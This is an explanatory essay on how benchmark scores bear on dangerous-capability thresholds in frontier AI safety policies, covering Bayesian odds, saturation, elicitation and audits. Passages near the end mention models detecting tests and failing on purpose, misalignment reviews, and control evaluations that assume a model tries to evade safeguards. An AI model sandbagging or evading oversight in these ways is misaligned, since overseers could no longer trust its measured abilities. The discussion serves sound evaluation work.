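# When rising benchmark scores do and do not raise the odds of dangerous AI capabilities

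## What is a dangerous capability threshold, and how do tests stand in for it?

A dangerous capability threshold is a level of ability, named in advance, at which an artificial intelligence (AI) model could seriously increase the risk of severe harm. The companies that train the most capable models publish safety policies that set these thresholds and describe the precautions they plan to take when a model reaches one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with such policies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Most of these companies use test results to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

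The tests are nearly always easier, cheaper or safer than the harm they stand in for. In an afternoon, a developer can score a model on a set of virology questions but cannot find out whether it would help a group of amateurs start an epidemic. Scores on such tests have climbed fast, and many people read the climb as a warning. Whether they are right depends on how the threshold is worded and on the reasoning that connects it to the test.

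### Three thresholds as they stood in late 2026

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a potentially catastrophic weapon and deploy it. The higher one concerns novel weapons, with consequences on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. A model reaches it if a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs from top programs could use the model to do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists in the world.

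In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI grades dangerous abilities as High or Critical. The framework requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before OpenAI deploys a High model, and even during development for a Critical model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a September 1, 2026 statement about a new model, gives two ways for a model to count as Critical in hacking. It can, without human help, find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks that exploit them. Or it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, start to finish, given only a general goal.

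Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets two thresholds for automated AI research, which it calls "critical capability levels". A model reaches the "acceleration" level once people have used it to speed up AI development substantially beyond its historical rate. It reaches the "automation" level when it can do all the work of any Google research team focused on improving AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost.

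Each of these definitions describes a feat or an effect in the world rather than a test score, in words ("significantly", "many", "substantially") that leave much to judgment. Anthropic writes in its policy that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold.

The definitions also change. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists changes to the thresholds for both novel weapons and AI research. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page shows four versions of its framework since May 2024. OpenAI was rewriting its own framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A 2024 forecast of when models would reach "the threshold" may therefore refer to a level that no company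 still uses.

### What developers test instead

The most direct test in biology would be to have volunteers try to make a biological weapon, but international treaty and national criminal codes forbid this, and the test would create the danger it was meant to measure. Even if it were legal, it would be expensive and slow, since a realistic weapons program could take a skilled team years. Hacking is easier to test directly. A company can attack its own copy of a web browser without harming anyone, though it cannot lawfully have a model attack other people's power stations. For AI research, the real task is harmless in itself, but it takes a whole laboratory many months, and by the time the result is in, the acceleration in research that the test was meant to detect has already happened.

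Developers use proxies, measurable things such as test scores that stand in for what they care about. The cheapest proxies are sets of written questions, for instance on how to troubleshoot a laboratory procedure. Like many other AI tests, these are benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Question sets measure knowledge, but a person can know a great deal about virology and still fail at laboratory work.

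Agent tasks resemble the dangerous act more closely. The model gets a computer, some tools and a goal, such as turning a known software flaw into a working attack, and has to take many steps on its own. Evaluators often summarize performance on tasks like these as a time horizon. A model with a four-hour horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person four hours. The four hours measure the difficulty of the work, and the model itself may finish in minutes or take longer than the person. Simulated networks are more realistic still. The model has to break into a mock company's machines and move between them, though these networks often lack the staff who would be watching a real one.

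Trials with people can measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with AI than with the other resources they would have had. Tests of the model alone can't measure this. Experimenters give one group access to the model and another group only ordinary resources, then set both the same task, usually a harmless stand-in for the dangerous one. The difference between the groups' results is the uplift, and its size depends on what the second group may use. In its misuse thresholds, Google DeepMind measures uplift against a world without generative AI. For novel weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing against a world with only the best models of 2023. If a company used last year's model as its baseline, it would find much less uplift from the same new model, and it could keep finding little each year while the total grew large.

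These results also depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to get a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools, computing budget and further training. A model that fails with one attempt and no tools may succeed with a hundred attempts and a good debugger. Google DeepMind's framework allows for this because outsiders may work much harder than the company's own testers did to draw out a dangerous ability. It makes an exception for AI research, where Google DeepMind expects no outside group to try much harder than Google does and may therefore use Google's own rate of progress as evidence.

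### From a score to a date

Someone who treats a rising score as a sign of approaching danger makes three inferences: that the score reflects an ability, that the ability would lead to harm in the world, and that today's level shows when the danger will arrive. Any one of these can be wrong even if the other two are right.

A benchmark score can understate a model's ability because of weak elicitation, or overstate it because of contamination, which happens when test material or its answers end up in the model's training data. OpenAI faced the second problem when Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark of attacks on known software flaws. The company did not trust the score, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws in V8, a widely used engine for running web code, that had become public only between June and August 2026. Astra did far better on this test than OpenAI's previous model,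 and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. These results are much better evidence of Astra's ability than its perfect score on ExploitBench.

Whether a model's ability leads to harm also depends on people, materials and defenses. Even if a model writes a flawless biological protocol, someone still has to carry it out, and a software flaw is of little use to an attacker once the software's owner has fixed it. Google DeepMind argues that a model with critical hacking ability does not need the strictest protection against theft because automated defense and social adaptation would reduce some of the damage. AI research has other limits. Anthropic warns in its policy that doubling researchers' productivity need not double the rate of progress, since a laboratory also needs computing power and time to run experiments.

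Predicting when models will reach a threshold requires both a trend and the threshold's position on it. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that one OpenAI model scored 27% in August 2025 on a capture-the-flag exercise, a hacking puzzle in which the solver has to retrieve a hidden piece of text, and that another scored 76% in November. A straight line through the two results would reach 100% about six weeks later. That doesn't tell us when models will reach the High threshold in hacking, because the two scores don't show where on the scale, or how far beyond it, that threshold lies.

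### Alert thresholds

Since nobody can locate a threshold exactly, a developer can set an alarm some way below it. The first version of Google DeepMind's framework (2024) promised "early warning evaluations", run often enough to give notice before a model reached a critical level. In the current version, the company also sets an alert threshold for each critical level, meant to show when a model might reach that level before the next full assessment.

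If the critical level on an ability scale is *C*, models gain at most *g* points a month, and the next assessment is *T* months away, the alert must be set no higher than *C* − *gT*. With a critical level of 80, a gain of 5 points a month and four months between assessments, the alert should be set at 60. If progress doubles to 10 points a month, the company has to lower the alert to 40 or test every two months. Google DeepMind allows for running the evaluations more often or adjusting the alert if the rate of progress suggests that the buffer between the alert and the critical level has become too small.

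In practice there is no such scale, and an alert threshold may draw on test results, expert opinion and other information. The arithmetic still shows that the scheme rests on the assumption that someone can put an upper limit on *g*. If an ability can increase suddenly, a model may go from below the alert threshold to above the critical level between one assessment and the next.

When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google DeepMind assesses how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response. If the model is still far from that level and the risk is acceptable, the response may include moving the alert threshold, which is sensible if the original was too cautious. An outsider who hears only that a model "reached an alert threshold" therefore learns little about whether it is dangerous, particularly if the company has not published where the threshold was set.

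### Treating a threshold as reached

A company has to decide how to handle a model before the evidence is complete, so its announcements mix findings with precautions. In December 2025, OpenAI was planning as though each new model could reach its High level for hacking, which was a policy about future models rather than a claim about any existing one. In February 2026, it deployed the first model that it "treated as" High. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra was Critical and was pausing internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security rules. OpenAI had taken a similar precaution in biology in June 2025, when it strengthened safeguards while its models were still approaching the High level.

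OpenAI did not say until September 1 that it believed Astra met the Critical threshold. By then it had evidence close to the wording of the definition. In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and chained them into an attack that took control of the underlying machine. It had also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user account full control. But the definition refers to "many" critical systems, and OpenAI's statement describes only one browser and one operating system. Concluding that Astra could do the same to many systems is an inference, though it seems a reasonable one.

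Anthropic declared its AI research threshold met before observing what it describes. The threshold can be met in two ways: a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or the rate of progress could double, plausibly in large part because of AI. The definition of doubling is unusually exact. If computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, models advance by a factor of 9. At double that rate, they would advance by a factor of 81 in one year, as much as in two normal years. Anthropic counts a doubling that it will "observe or expect", whereas Google DeepMind's acceleration level, as worded, applies only after the speed-up has occurred.

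*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traced what followed through the company's stock market filings. On November 9 Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. The next day it announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The two statements are compatible. Benchmark trends lag behind the research that produces them, and the company had acknowledged in an earlier filing that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards.

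Outside reviewers could not settle whether the models had crossed the threshold either. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that, by METR's calculation, Anthropic's private figures implied an acceleration of 1.97 times, just below the policy's threshold of 2. In the policy's example, that is the difference between 76-fold and 81-fold progress in a year, which is far too small to measure with confidence. Most of the METR and Anthropic researchers involved leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by July. Cotra looked at the later evidence in METR's public report and concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*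 (2026) that the company had crossed it by then. Readers can check only part of the case because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's evaluators found most informative, as they disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They also said that much of this evidence was open to more than one reading.

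## What does a score say about whether a threshold has been crossed?

A single test result rarely settles whether a model has a dangerous capability, but it should change one's estimate of how likely that is. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the size of that change.

### The odds arithmetic

Let *C* mean that the model has the capability, *not-C* that it lacks it, and *R* the result of a test. The chance of the capability, given the result, is

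P(*C* | *R*) = P(*R* | *C*) × P(*C*) / P(*R*)

and the chance that the model lacks it is

P(*not-C* | *R*) = P(*R* | *not-C*) × P(*not-C*) / P(*R*).

Dividing the first line by the second removes P(*R*) and leaves the odds form of the rule:

P(*C* | *R*) / P(*not-C* | *R*) = [P(*R* | *C*) / P(*R* | *not-C*)] × [P(*C*) / P(*not-C*)].

The last bracket is the prior odds, or the odds before the test. The bracket before it is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the capability is present divided by its probability if the capability is absent. Multiplying the two gives the odds after the test, which are the same as the prior odds if the ratio is 1.

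Suppose evaluators think there is a 10% chance that a new model has some capability, so the odds are 1 to 9, or about 0.11. A model that has the capability passes their test 95% of the time, and a model that lacks it passes 30% of the time. A pass multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, 0.95/0.30 or about 3.2, which raises them to about 0.35 and the chance to about 26%. The ratio for a fail is 0.05/0.70, or about 0.07, which lowers the chance to about 0.8%.

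Counting models gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 have the capability, and 95 of those pass. Of the 900 that lack it, 270 pass. So 95 of the 365 models that pass have the capability, compared with 5 of the 635 that fail.

Other tests give very different results from the same 10% starting point:

| Test | Capable models that pass | Incapable models that pass | Chance after a pass | Chance after a fail |
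|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first example | 95% | 30% | 26% | 0.8% |
| The same, but incapable models usually pass | 95% | 90% | 10.5% | 5.3% |
| A very easy test | 99.9% | 90% | 11% | 0.1% |
| A very hard test | 30% | 1% | 77% | 7.3% |
| The first example with weak elicitation | 60% | 30% | 18% | 6% |

Passing an easy test is weak evidence that a model has a dangerous capability, since models without it pass too. Failing can be strong evidence that the model lacks it, provided that capable models almost never fail. Developers therefore use sub-threshold evaluations, which are tests easier than the dangerous task, to show that a model is still far from a threshold. On a hard test, a pass is more informative than a fail. OpenAI learned a lot when Astra found unreported flaws in a well-defended browser engine, because few incapable models could do that. It would have learned much less if Astra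 had found none, because a capable model could easily have failed to find any too.

The last row uses the same test questions as the first example, but weak elicitation causes more of the capable models to fail, so a model that fails has a 6% chance of having the capability instead of 0.8%.

In practice nobody can look these percentages up, because evaluators have no collection of models known to be dangerous, whereas doctors can try a diagnostic test on patients known to have the disease. Evaluators sometimes use human experts as a stand-in. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template policy for developers whose models lag behind the best, lists an average expert score of 38% on BioLP-Bench, a test about biological laboratory protocols. OpenAI's o1 scored 33%. Since people who can do the work also get most of the questions wrong, o1's low score is weak evidence that it lacked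 their knowledge.

Adding more tests helps less when the model fails them for the same reason. If the results were independent, failing two separate tests like the one in the first example would cut the chance from 10% to about 0.06%. But if the model failed both because it lacked the same tool, the second failure adds no reassurance.

### Gains that everyone expected

The same arithmetic shows when a higher score is news. Suppose the last model scored 60 on a benchmark and a forecaster gives even odds to two views about the next one. On the fast view, which has models crossing a threshold within a year, it will score about 75. On the slow view it will score about 65. Scores scatter around either prediction with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the scatter follows a bell curve, the likelihood ratio in favor of the fast view for a score of *x* is

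e^(0.4(*x* − 70)).

The forecaster expects 70 on average. If the model scores 70, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay even, although the score rose 10 points. A score of 75 raises the chance of the fast view to 88%, while a score of 65 cuts it to 12%, even though the new model is still better than the old one.

So how much a result should change a forecaster's level of concern depends on how far it departs from the forecast. The new model in this example is closer to the threshold than its predecessor, but the forecaster had already allowed for that. Someone who had assumed that progress would stop at 60 would learn more from a score of 70. Public reactions to benchmark records often leave out the forecast, which makes it hard to tell whether a record should make anyone more worried than before.

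### How developers rule a capability out

For several years, AI companies defended their releases mainly by "ruling out", or arguing from poor test results that a model lacks a dangerous capability. METR's template for doing this properly has evaluators identify tasks that a model must be able to do to have the capability, then show that the model "robustly" cannot do them. They have to try as hard as a malicious actor with full access to the model might, using further training, better prompts, extra tools or several copies of the model working together. Developers repeat the exercise at least every six months, and whenever they train a model with at least four times the effective computing power of the last one they tested.

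In Bayes' rule, the probability that a capable model fails is low if the test uses prerequisite tasks and evaluators work to elicit the model's abilities. Much early practice was less demanding. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, an article from early 2025, describes an implicit argument of "safety through incompetence": a model that does badly on a biology quiz can hardly help anyone build a biological weapon. Lawrence Chan, a researcher at METR, told Transformer that models were reaching the maximum scores on benchmarks faster and faster. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions written to be hard to answer with a web search, came out in 2023, and models matched human experts on it within a year. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the research group Redwood Research, predicted that "inability arguments will fail over the next year".

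When a model passes a test that its predecessors failed, the developer loses the reassurance that a fail would have given, even if the pass is very weak evidence of danger. In the table's very easy test, a pass raises the chance that the model is dangerous only from 10% to 11%, but a fail would have lowered it to 0.1%. The developer could report 0.1% for the earlier models but has to report 11% for this one, so it now needs some other reason to believe the model is safe.

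### Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic reached this point in early 2026 with Claude Opus 4.6. On METR's suite of software tasks, the model had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval that extended to 60 hours. The interval was so wide because the model succeeded on more than 80% of the tasks and reliably failed only a dozen or so. An upper limit on ability has to be estimated from failures, and there were too few to locate it precisely. If a threshold had been set at 40 hours, the best estimate would have put Opus 4.6 well below it, but the interval would not have ruled out that the model was above it.

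Scores on most of Anthropic's own tests of autonomous work had also reached their maximum. To decide whether Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. It reported that none of them thought the model met the threshold.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines that survey in detail. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could take over an entry-level researcher's job within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Respondents had to choose this answer whether they thought the chance was 1% or 45%, although a 45% chance would be a reason to prepare for the threshold immediately.

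Five of the 16 first gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It did not follow up with the people who had given the reassuring answer. METR saw no reason to think the company had pressured anyone strongly, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. One of the five never directly answered the question as Anthropic meant it. METR (2026) objected, in its summary of the first version of the review, that the company had counted this missing answer as a negative one. By METR's count, fifteen people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one gave no direct answer.

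The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. It described them as a main input to ruling the threshold in or out, and it asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see". After running trials of how much AI speeds up programmers, METR doubted that people can accurately judge such effects on their own work. The 16 respondents also worked with the same model at the same company, and if they shared a blind spot, their answers were closer to one piece of evidence than to 16.

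METR concluded that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's finding of very low risk if it had seen only the report. It accepted the finding because of its own evaluations and because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports that it was automating any dangerous field of research. This record of public use is good evidence, but a developer can get it only by releasing the model first. METR also pointed out that ruling out full automation is not enough, because a model that did all the engineering and ran and analyzed all the experiments could still speed up AI research enormously, with humans choosing only the overall direction.

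Anthropic's next report, in August, had the same difficulty. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a cybersecurity blog, the company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but was noticeably less confident because its best task-based tests had saturated.

### How common saturation is

Opus 4.6 could be an unusual case, so it helps to know how many benchmarks are in this state. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 text-based benchmarks drawn from 61 technical reports by large developers and from widely cited papers. All 60 had clear scoring rules and reasonably current public results. A team of 23 researchers recorded each benchmark's age, size, format and other properties.

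To measure saturation, the researchers compared the best model's score, *s*₁, with the fifth best, *s*₅. They divided the gap by an estimate of the random error in it:

*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / √[(*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)) / *m*]

where *m* is the square root of the number of test questions. The saturation index is e^(−*R*²). It is close to 1 when the top models are too close together to tell apart and close to 0 when the differences are clear. On a 400-question benchmark where the best model scores 95% and the fifth best 93%, the index is 0.93.

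Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which the study calls high saturation, and 14 had an index of at least 0.9. But these counts depend heavily on the choice of *m*. Setting *m* to the full number of questions, as in the usual formula for sampling error, lowers the index in the 400-question example from 0.93 to 0.24, or from "very high" to "low". When the researchers made this change for all the benchmarks, only 18% stayed in the same category out of five, but the ranking from most to least saturated hardly changed. The study is therefore better evidence of how saturated the benchmarks are relative to each other than of whether about half are highly saturated.

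Of the benchmarks over five years old, 54.5% were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those under two. That difference was not statistically significant, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in AI evaluation, treats it as only suggestive. The 42.9% is perhaps more important, since it means that within two years of release, many benchmarks could no longer separate the best models. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, but this is partly a result of the formula, because more questions mean a smaller error and so a lower index for the same gap.

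Akhtar and colleagues also looked at common defenses. Asking for free-form answers instead of multiple choice made no clear difference. Benchmarks written by experts seemed to last longer than others of similar age. Private questions did not appear to help, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had private test sets, which is too few to show much.

The index measures whether the top models differ from one another, so it is not quite the right measure for ruling out a dangerous capability. The top models could all be stuck at 30%, which Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation. A dangerous-capability test with those scores would be useless for ranking the models but could still support an argument that none of them has the capability. That argument fails when models get nearly everything right, or when the questions they still miss are defective, because failing a defective question is not evidence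 of a model's limits. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that many of the tasks models often failed on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, had checks that rejected correct solutions.

If a benchmark is a valid measure of some skill, near-perfect scores show that models have mastered the skill, so saturation doesn't always mean that the test is faulty. *EvalSafetyGap* adds that a saturated benchmark can still serve as a coarse filter. If a developer's model does badly on a test that the leading models all pass, the developer has good evidence that its model is well behind them.

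### Why a score is a lower bound

A model that completes a task can do at least that much. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found how to bring it out. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) conclude in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can set lower bounds on a model's capabilities but not upper bounds.

On one set of tests, GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a common software flaw in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. Another team then gave the same model better tools and procedures, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times. The model itself had not changed, so it would have been wrong to rule out a hacking ability based on the 5% score.

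A score also depends on how much computing the test allows. Most tests stop an AI agent once it has used a set number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. For *More compute, more capability* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran the same models with small and large token budgets on tasks in hacking, software, mathematics and other fields. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on software engineering benchmarks by about 25%. In AISI's own hacking tests, agents solved about 8% of the tasks only when they had at least 10 million tokens, and a few tasks took as many as 50 million.

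The budget affects the hardest tasks most. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in line with the time a skilled person would need. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and those are usually closest to the dangerous act. In one simulated network attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

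For hacking tasks, AISI calculates a stricter time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time instead of half. The best models had a horizon of about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task, and about 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models also gained more from a large budget than older ones did, as AISI and the security company Irregular had found earlier. As a result, the trend for models released over the previous year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. A horizon that seems to double every five months at the smaller budget would double about every three at the larger one. A company that sets its alert thresholds using the slower rate could find that a model has passed them well before it expected.

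AISI knew that its limit of 2.5 million tokens hid some ability. It estimated that, within that limit, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on hacking tasks that take experts 16 minutes. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports the institute's reason for keeping the limit: without it, "success rates are so high that time horizons become impossible to calculate". Evaluators with a fixed set of tasks may therefore have to choose between restricting the model, which gives a number that is too low, and letting it work freely, which gives no upper estimate.

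Barnett and Thiergart go further than this evidence requires when they write that a failed test does not on its own provide strong evidence that a model lacks a capability. They are right if "strong evidence" means proof, since someone may always find a better method. But under Bayes' rule, the strength of the evidence depends on how often a capable model would fail. If testers have tried many tools, trained the model on similar tasks and raised the budget until the results stopped improving, a capable model would seldom fail, so a failure makes a hidden capability much less likely. Their argument is much stronger when applied to the quick, cheap tests that developers have often used.

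Plotting scores against budget is a partial check. If scores are still rising when the test stops, a larger budget would probably raise them further. If they have flattened, more tokens alone are unlikely to help. AISI found that every model stopped improving within its usual budget on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. It suspects that extra computing power helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. Even a flat curve doesn't resolve the GPT-4 Turbo problem, because better tools could raise scores at every budget.

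How much elicitation is enough depends on the danger. For misuse, Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluators need only be better at drawing out the model's abilities than the attackers they are worried about. That is feasible against amateurs, but much harder against a government with its own specialists or anyone who has stolen the model and can retrain it. A model acting on its own against its developer's wishes may be able to use abilities that no human tester has brought out. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently, for instance by failing on purpose. Anthropic lists both hidden capabilities and undetected awareness of tests among the limitations of its August report.

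### Low risk because the models could not do enough

METR's review of another part of that report shows how much a safety argument can still depend on ruling out dangerous capabilities. Anthropic had argued that there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims that their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess about the models of July 2026, mainly because those models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards and to its training of the models to behave well.

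The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. The second criticism is more damaging, because an assessment that would probably come out as "low" whether the risk was low or high has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and shouldn't change anyone's estimate of the risk by much.

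When a conclusion that risk is low depends on models being limited, each gain in scores weakens it, even if no single score shows that a model is dangerous. If safeguards do not improve in the meantime, the estimate of risk should go up even if nobody has found new signs of misalignment.

### Harder tests, trials and audits

In principle, evaluators can keep ruling capabilities out by writing harder tests, since a suite with tasks far beyond current models will again produce failures. Akhtar and colleagues recommend larger question sets, more difficult examples and regular replacement of old material. But difficult tests are expensive to make. GPQA cost about $100,000, which many academics considered a lot in 2024. To measure how long a task takes a skilled person, evaluators have to pay skilled people to do it. Having two people each do 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and, at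 $300 an hour, cost $960,000, not including the cost of designing the tasks.

Time may be a bigger obstacle than money. A suite of week-long tasks takes many months to build, and models may have caught up with it by the time it is ready. Early in 2026, Chan expected that if progress continued at the same pace, by mid-2027 no benchmark made in 2026 or earlier would be able to rule out dangerous capabilities in the leading models. Evaluators can also use problems that nobody has solved yet, or software flaws that have just become public, as OpenAI did with Astra. Once the solutions are public, contamination becomes possible and evaluators need a new set.

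Trials with people avoid some of these problems because they measure uplift directly. If novices with the model do no better than novices without it, that is better evidence than any quiz score that the model hasn't crossed the threshold. But trials take months, and the developer may have released a stronger model by the time the results are ready. The result also holds only for the amount of help and practice the participants had. A null result from people who used the model for an afternoon would be little evidence about people who spent a year learning to use it well.

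Outside auditors can use evidence that no public benchmark provides, such as internal monitoring and records of how a company's staff use its models. A company also has an interest in publishing reassuring results, so we would expect a reassuring report from the company alone whether or not its model is safe. An independent reviewer with good access makes it less likely that a dangerous model gets such a report. In the misalignment review, examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

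How much an audit adds depends on its terms. Jurkovic and colleagues based their fairly brief review solely on Anthropic's internal report, and the company could veto publication, though it asked for no redactions. A veto weakens a favorable review as evidence, because the company might have blocked an unfavorable one. For the earlier review of the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders could at least have noticed if it never came out. That review began on March 6 and appeared on May 8, long after the model's release.

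Faster audits have had to rely more on information from the company. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 for its release in September, it worked mostly from scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee, all provided by Anthropic. METR ran a few of its own tests during ten business days of access. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary, although METR approved the final text.

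When auditors get deeper access, less of their work can be made public. Anthropic said it redacted METR's autumn assessment to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That concern is reasonable, because publishing a laboratory's best methods could itself bring dangerous capabilities closer. But the redactions mean readers have to trust the auditors' judgment.

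Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks people are discussing audits that the science cannot yet support. A financial auditor checks a company's figures against accepted standards, whereas there are no settled measurements for the risk of losing control of AI, and companies do not make structured claims that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute. She also notes that a model may score well on behavioral tests only because training has taught it to do well on those tests.

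All three remedies can make it possible again to rule out a capability, but only if the model still lacks it. Once a model has the capability, a better test will show that it does, and the developer has to argue that its safeguards would prevent the harm. Researchers have begun to test this directly through control evaluations, which Transformer describes. A team assumes that the model is trying to get around the safety measures and checks whether it could succeed. In early 2025, Chan said the field was "not at all" ready to rely on such evidence. The October 2026 review suggests that the problem remained, because it still accepted that the risk was low mainly on the basis of what the models could not do.

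## Do equal gains in score mean equal steps towards a threshold?

A developer that relies on its models being unable to do something dangerous needs to estimate how long that will remain true. This requires knowing how far the models are from the threshold and how fast they are approaching it. Whether differences between test scores can measure either one depends on the kind of scale the scores form.

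### Order, distance and ratio

An ordinal scale only ranks things. Finishing places in a race are ordinal, because the runner-up may have finished a second or an hour behind the winner. On an interval scale, equal differences stand for equal amounts, so a room that warms from 10°C to 15°C gains as much temperature as one that warms from 20°C to 25°C. But zero on the Celsius scale is only a convention, so 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. A ratio scale, such as length, also has a true zero, so one thing can be twice as long as another.

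Ranking is enough to tell whether a model is above or below a threshold, but measuring how far below it is takes at least an interval scale, on which equal differences represent equal amounts of capability. Suppose three models released a year apart score 50%, 73% and 88% on a benchmark, and the threshold is 95%. In percentage points, the yearly gain has shrunk from 23 to 15, and at last year's pace models would gain the remaining 7 points in about six months. If the scores are converted to the natural logarithm of the odds of a right answer, they become about 0, 1 and 2, and the threshold becomes about 3. On this scale progress has been steady, and the threshold is about a year away. Both scales rank the models the same way, and the scores alone can't show which scale is right.

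In the essay *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that every existing measure of AI ability has this problem. Inferring an ability from a score takes two steps, first from the score to whatever the test measures, and then from that to what people care about. Both steps can be inexact and still preserve the order of the scores. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 in a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than someone who gets 4, but we can't conclude that the first person is 50% better. Differences and ratios between scores carry over to ability only if each step is almost exact.

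### Raw scores and chess ratings

A benchmark score is a ratio scale for counting right answers, because 20% is twice as many as 10%, but it is a much weaker scale for measuring ability. A model that scores zero usually has some ability, and one that scores 100% has not necessarily mastered the subject. A percentage point can also matter much more in one part of the range than in another. Lewis contrasts an autopilot, where only the last fraction of a percent makes the system usable, with scientific breakthroughs, where even a low success rate would be transformative. Dangerous work probably includes both kinds. For an attacker who can retry many times unnoticed, a rise from 0% to 2% could matter more than one from 50% to 90%. Someone following a long laboratory procedure, with no way to tell which step went wrong, needs high reliability at every step.

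Elo ratings, which chess organizations use to rank players, come closer to an interval scale. The gap between two ratings gives the chance that player A beats player B:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*S*_B − *S*_A)/400))

In the Elo rating system, a player with a 100-point lead has a 64% chance of winning, whether the players are beginners or champions. Evaluators can rate AI models in the same way by treating each test question as an opponent. A model that gets 50% of questions right has odds of 1 to 1, twice the odds of a model that gets 33% right (about 1 to 2).

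These are equal steps in the odds of winning, which need not be equal steps in ability. Lewis imagines two job applicants, one 10% more productive than the other. An employer who can detect differences of 1% will nearly always hire the better one, while an employer who notices only differences of 50% will choose almost at random. A rating based on the first employer's choices would show a huge gap between the applicants, and one based on the second's would show hardly any. Similarly, a new model might beat its predecessor on almost every comparison in a sensitive test and still be only slightly closer to a dangerous capability.

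### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most benchmarks are useful for only a few years, so the research group Epoch AI joins many of them into one long scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which they first applied to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assume that

score = logistic(slope × (model ability − benchmark difficulty)),

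where logistic(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A computer then searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the scores at once.

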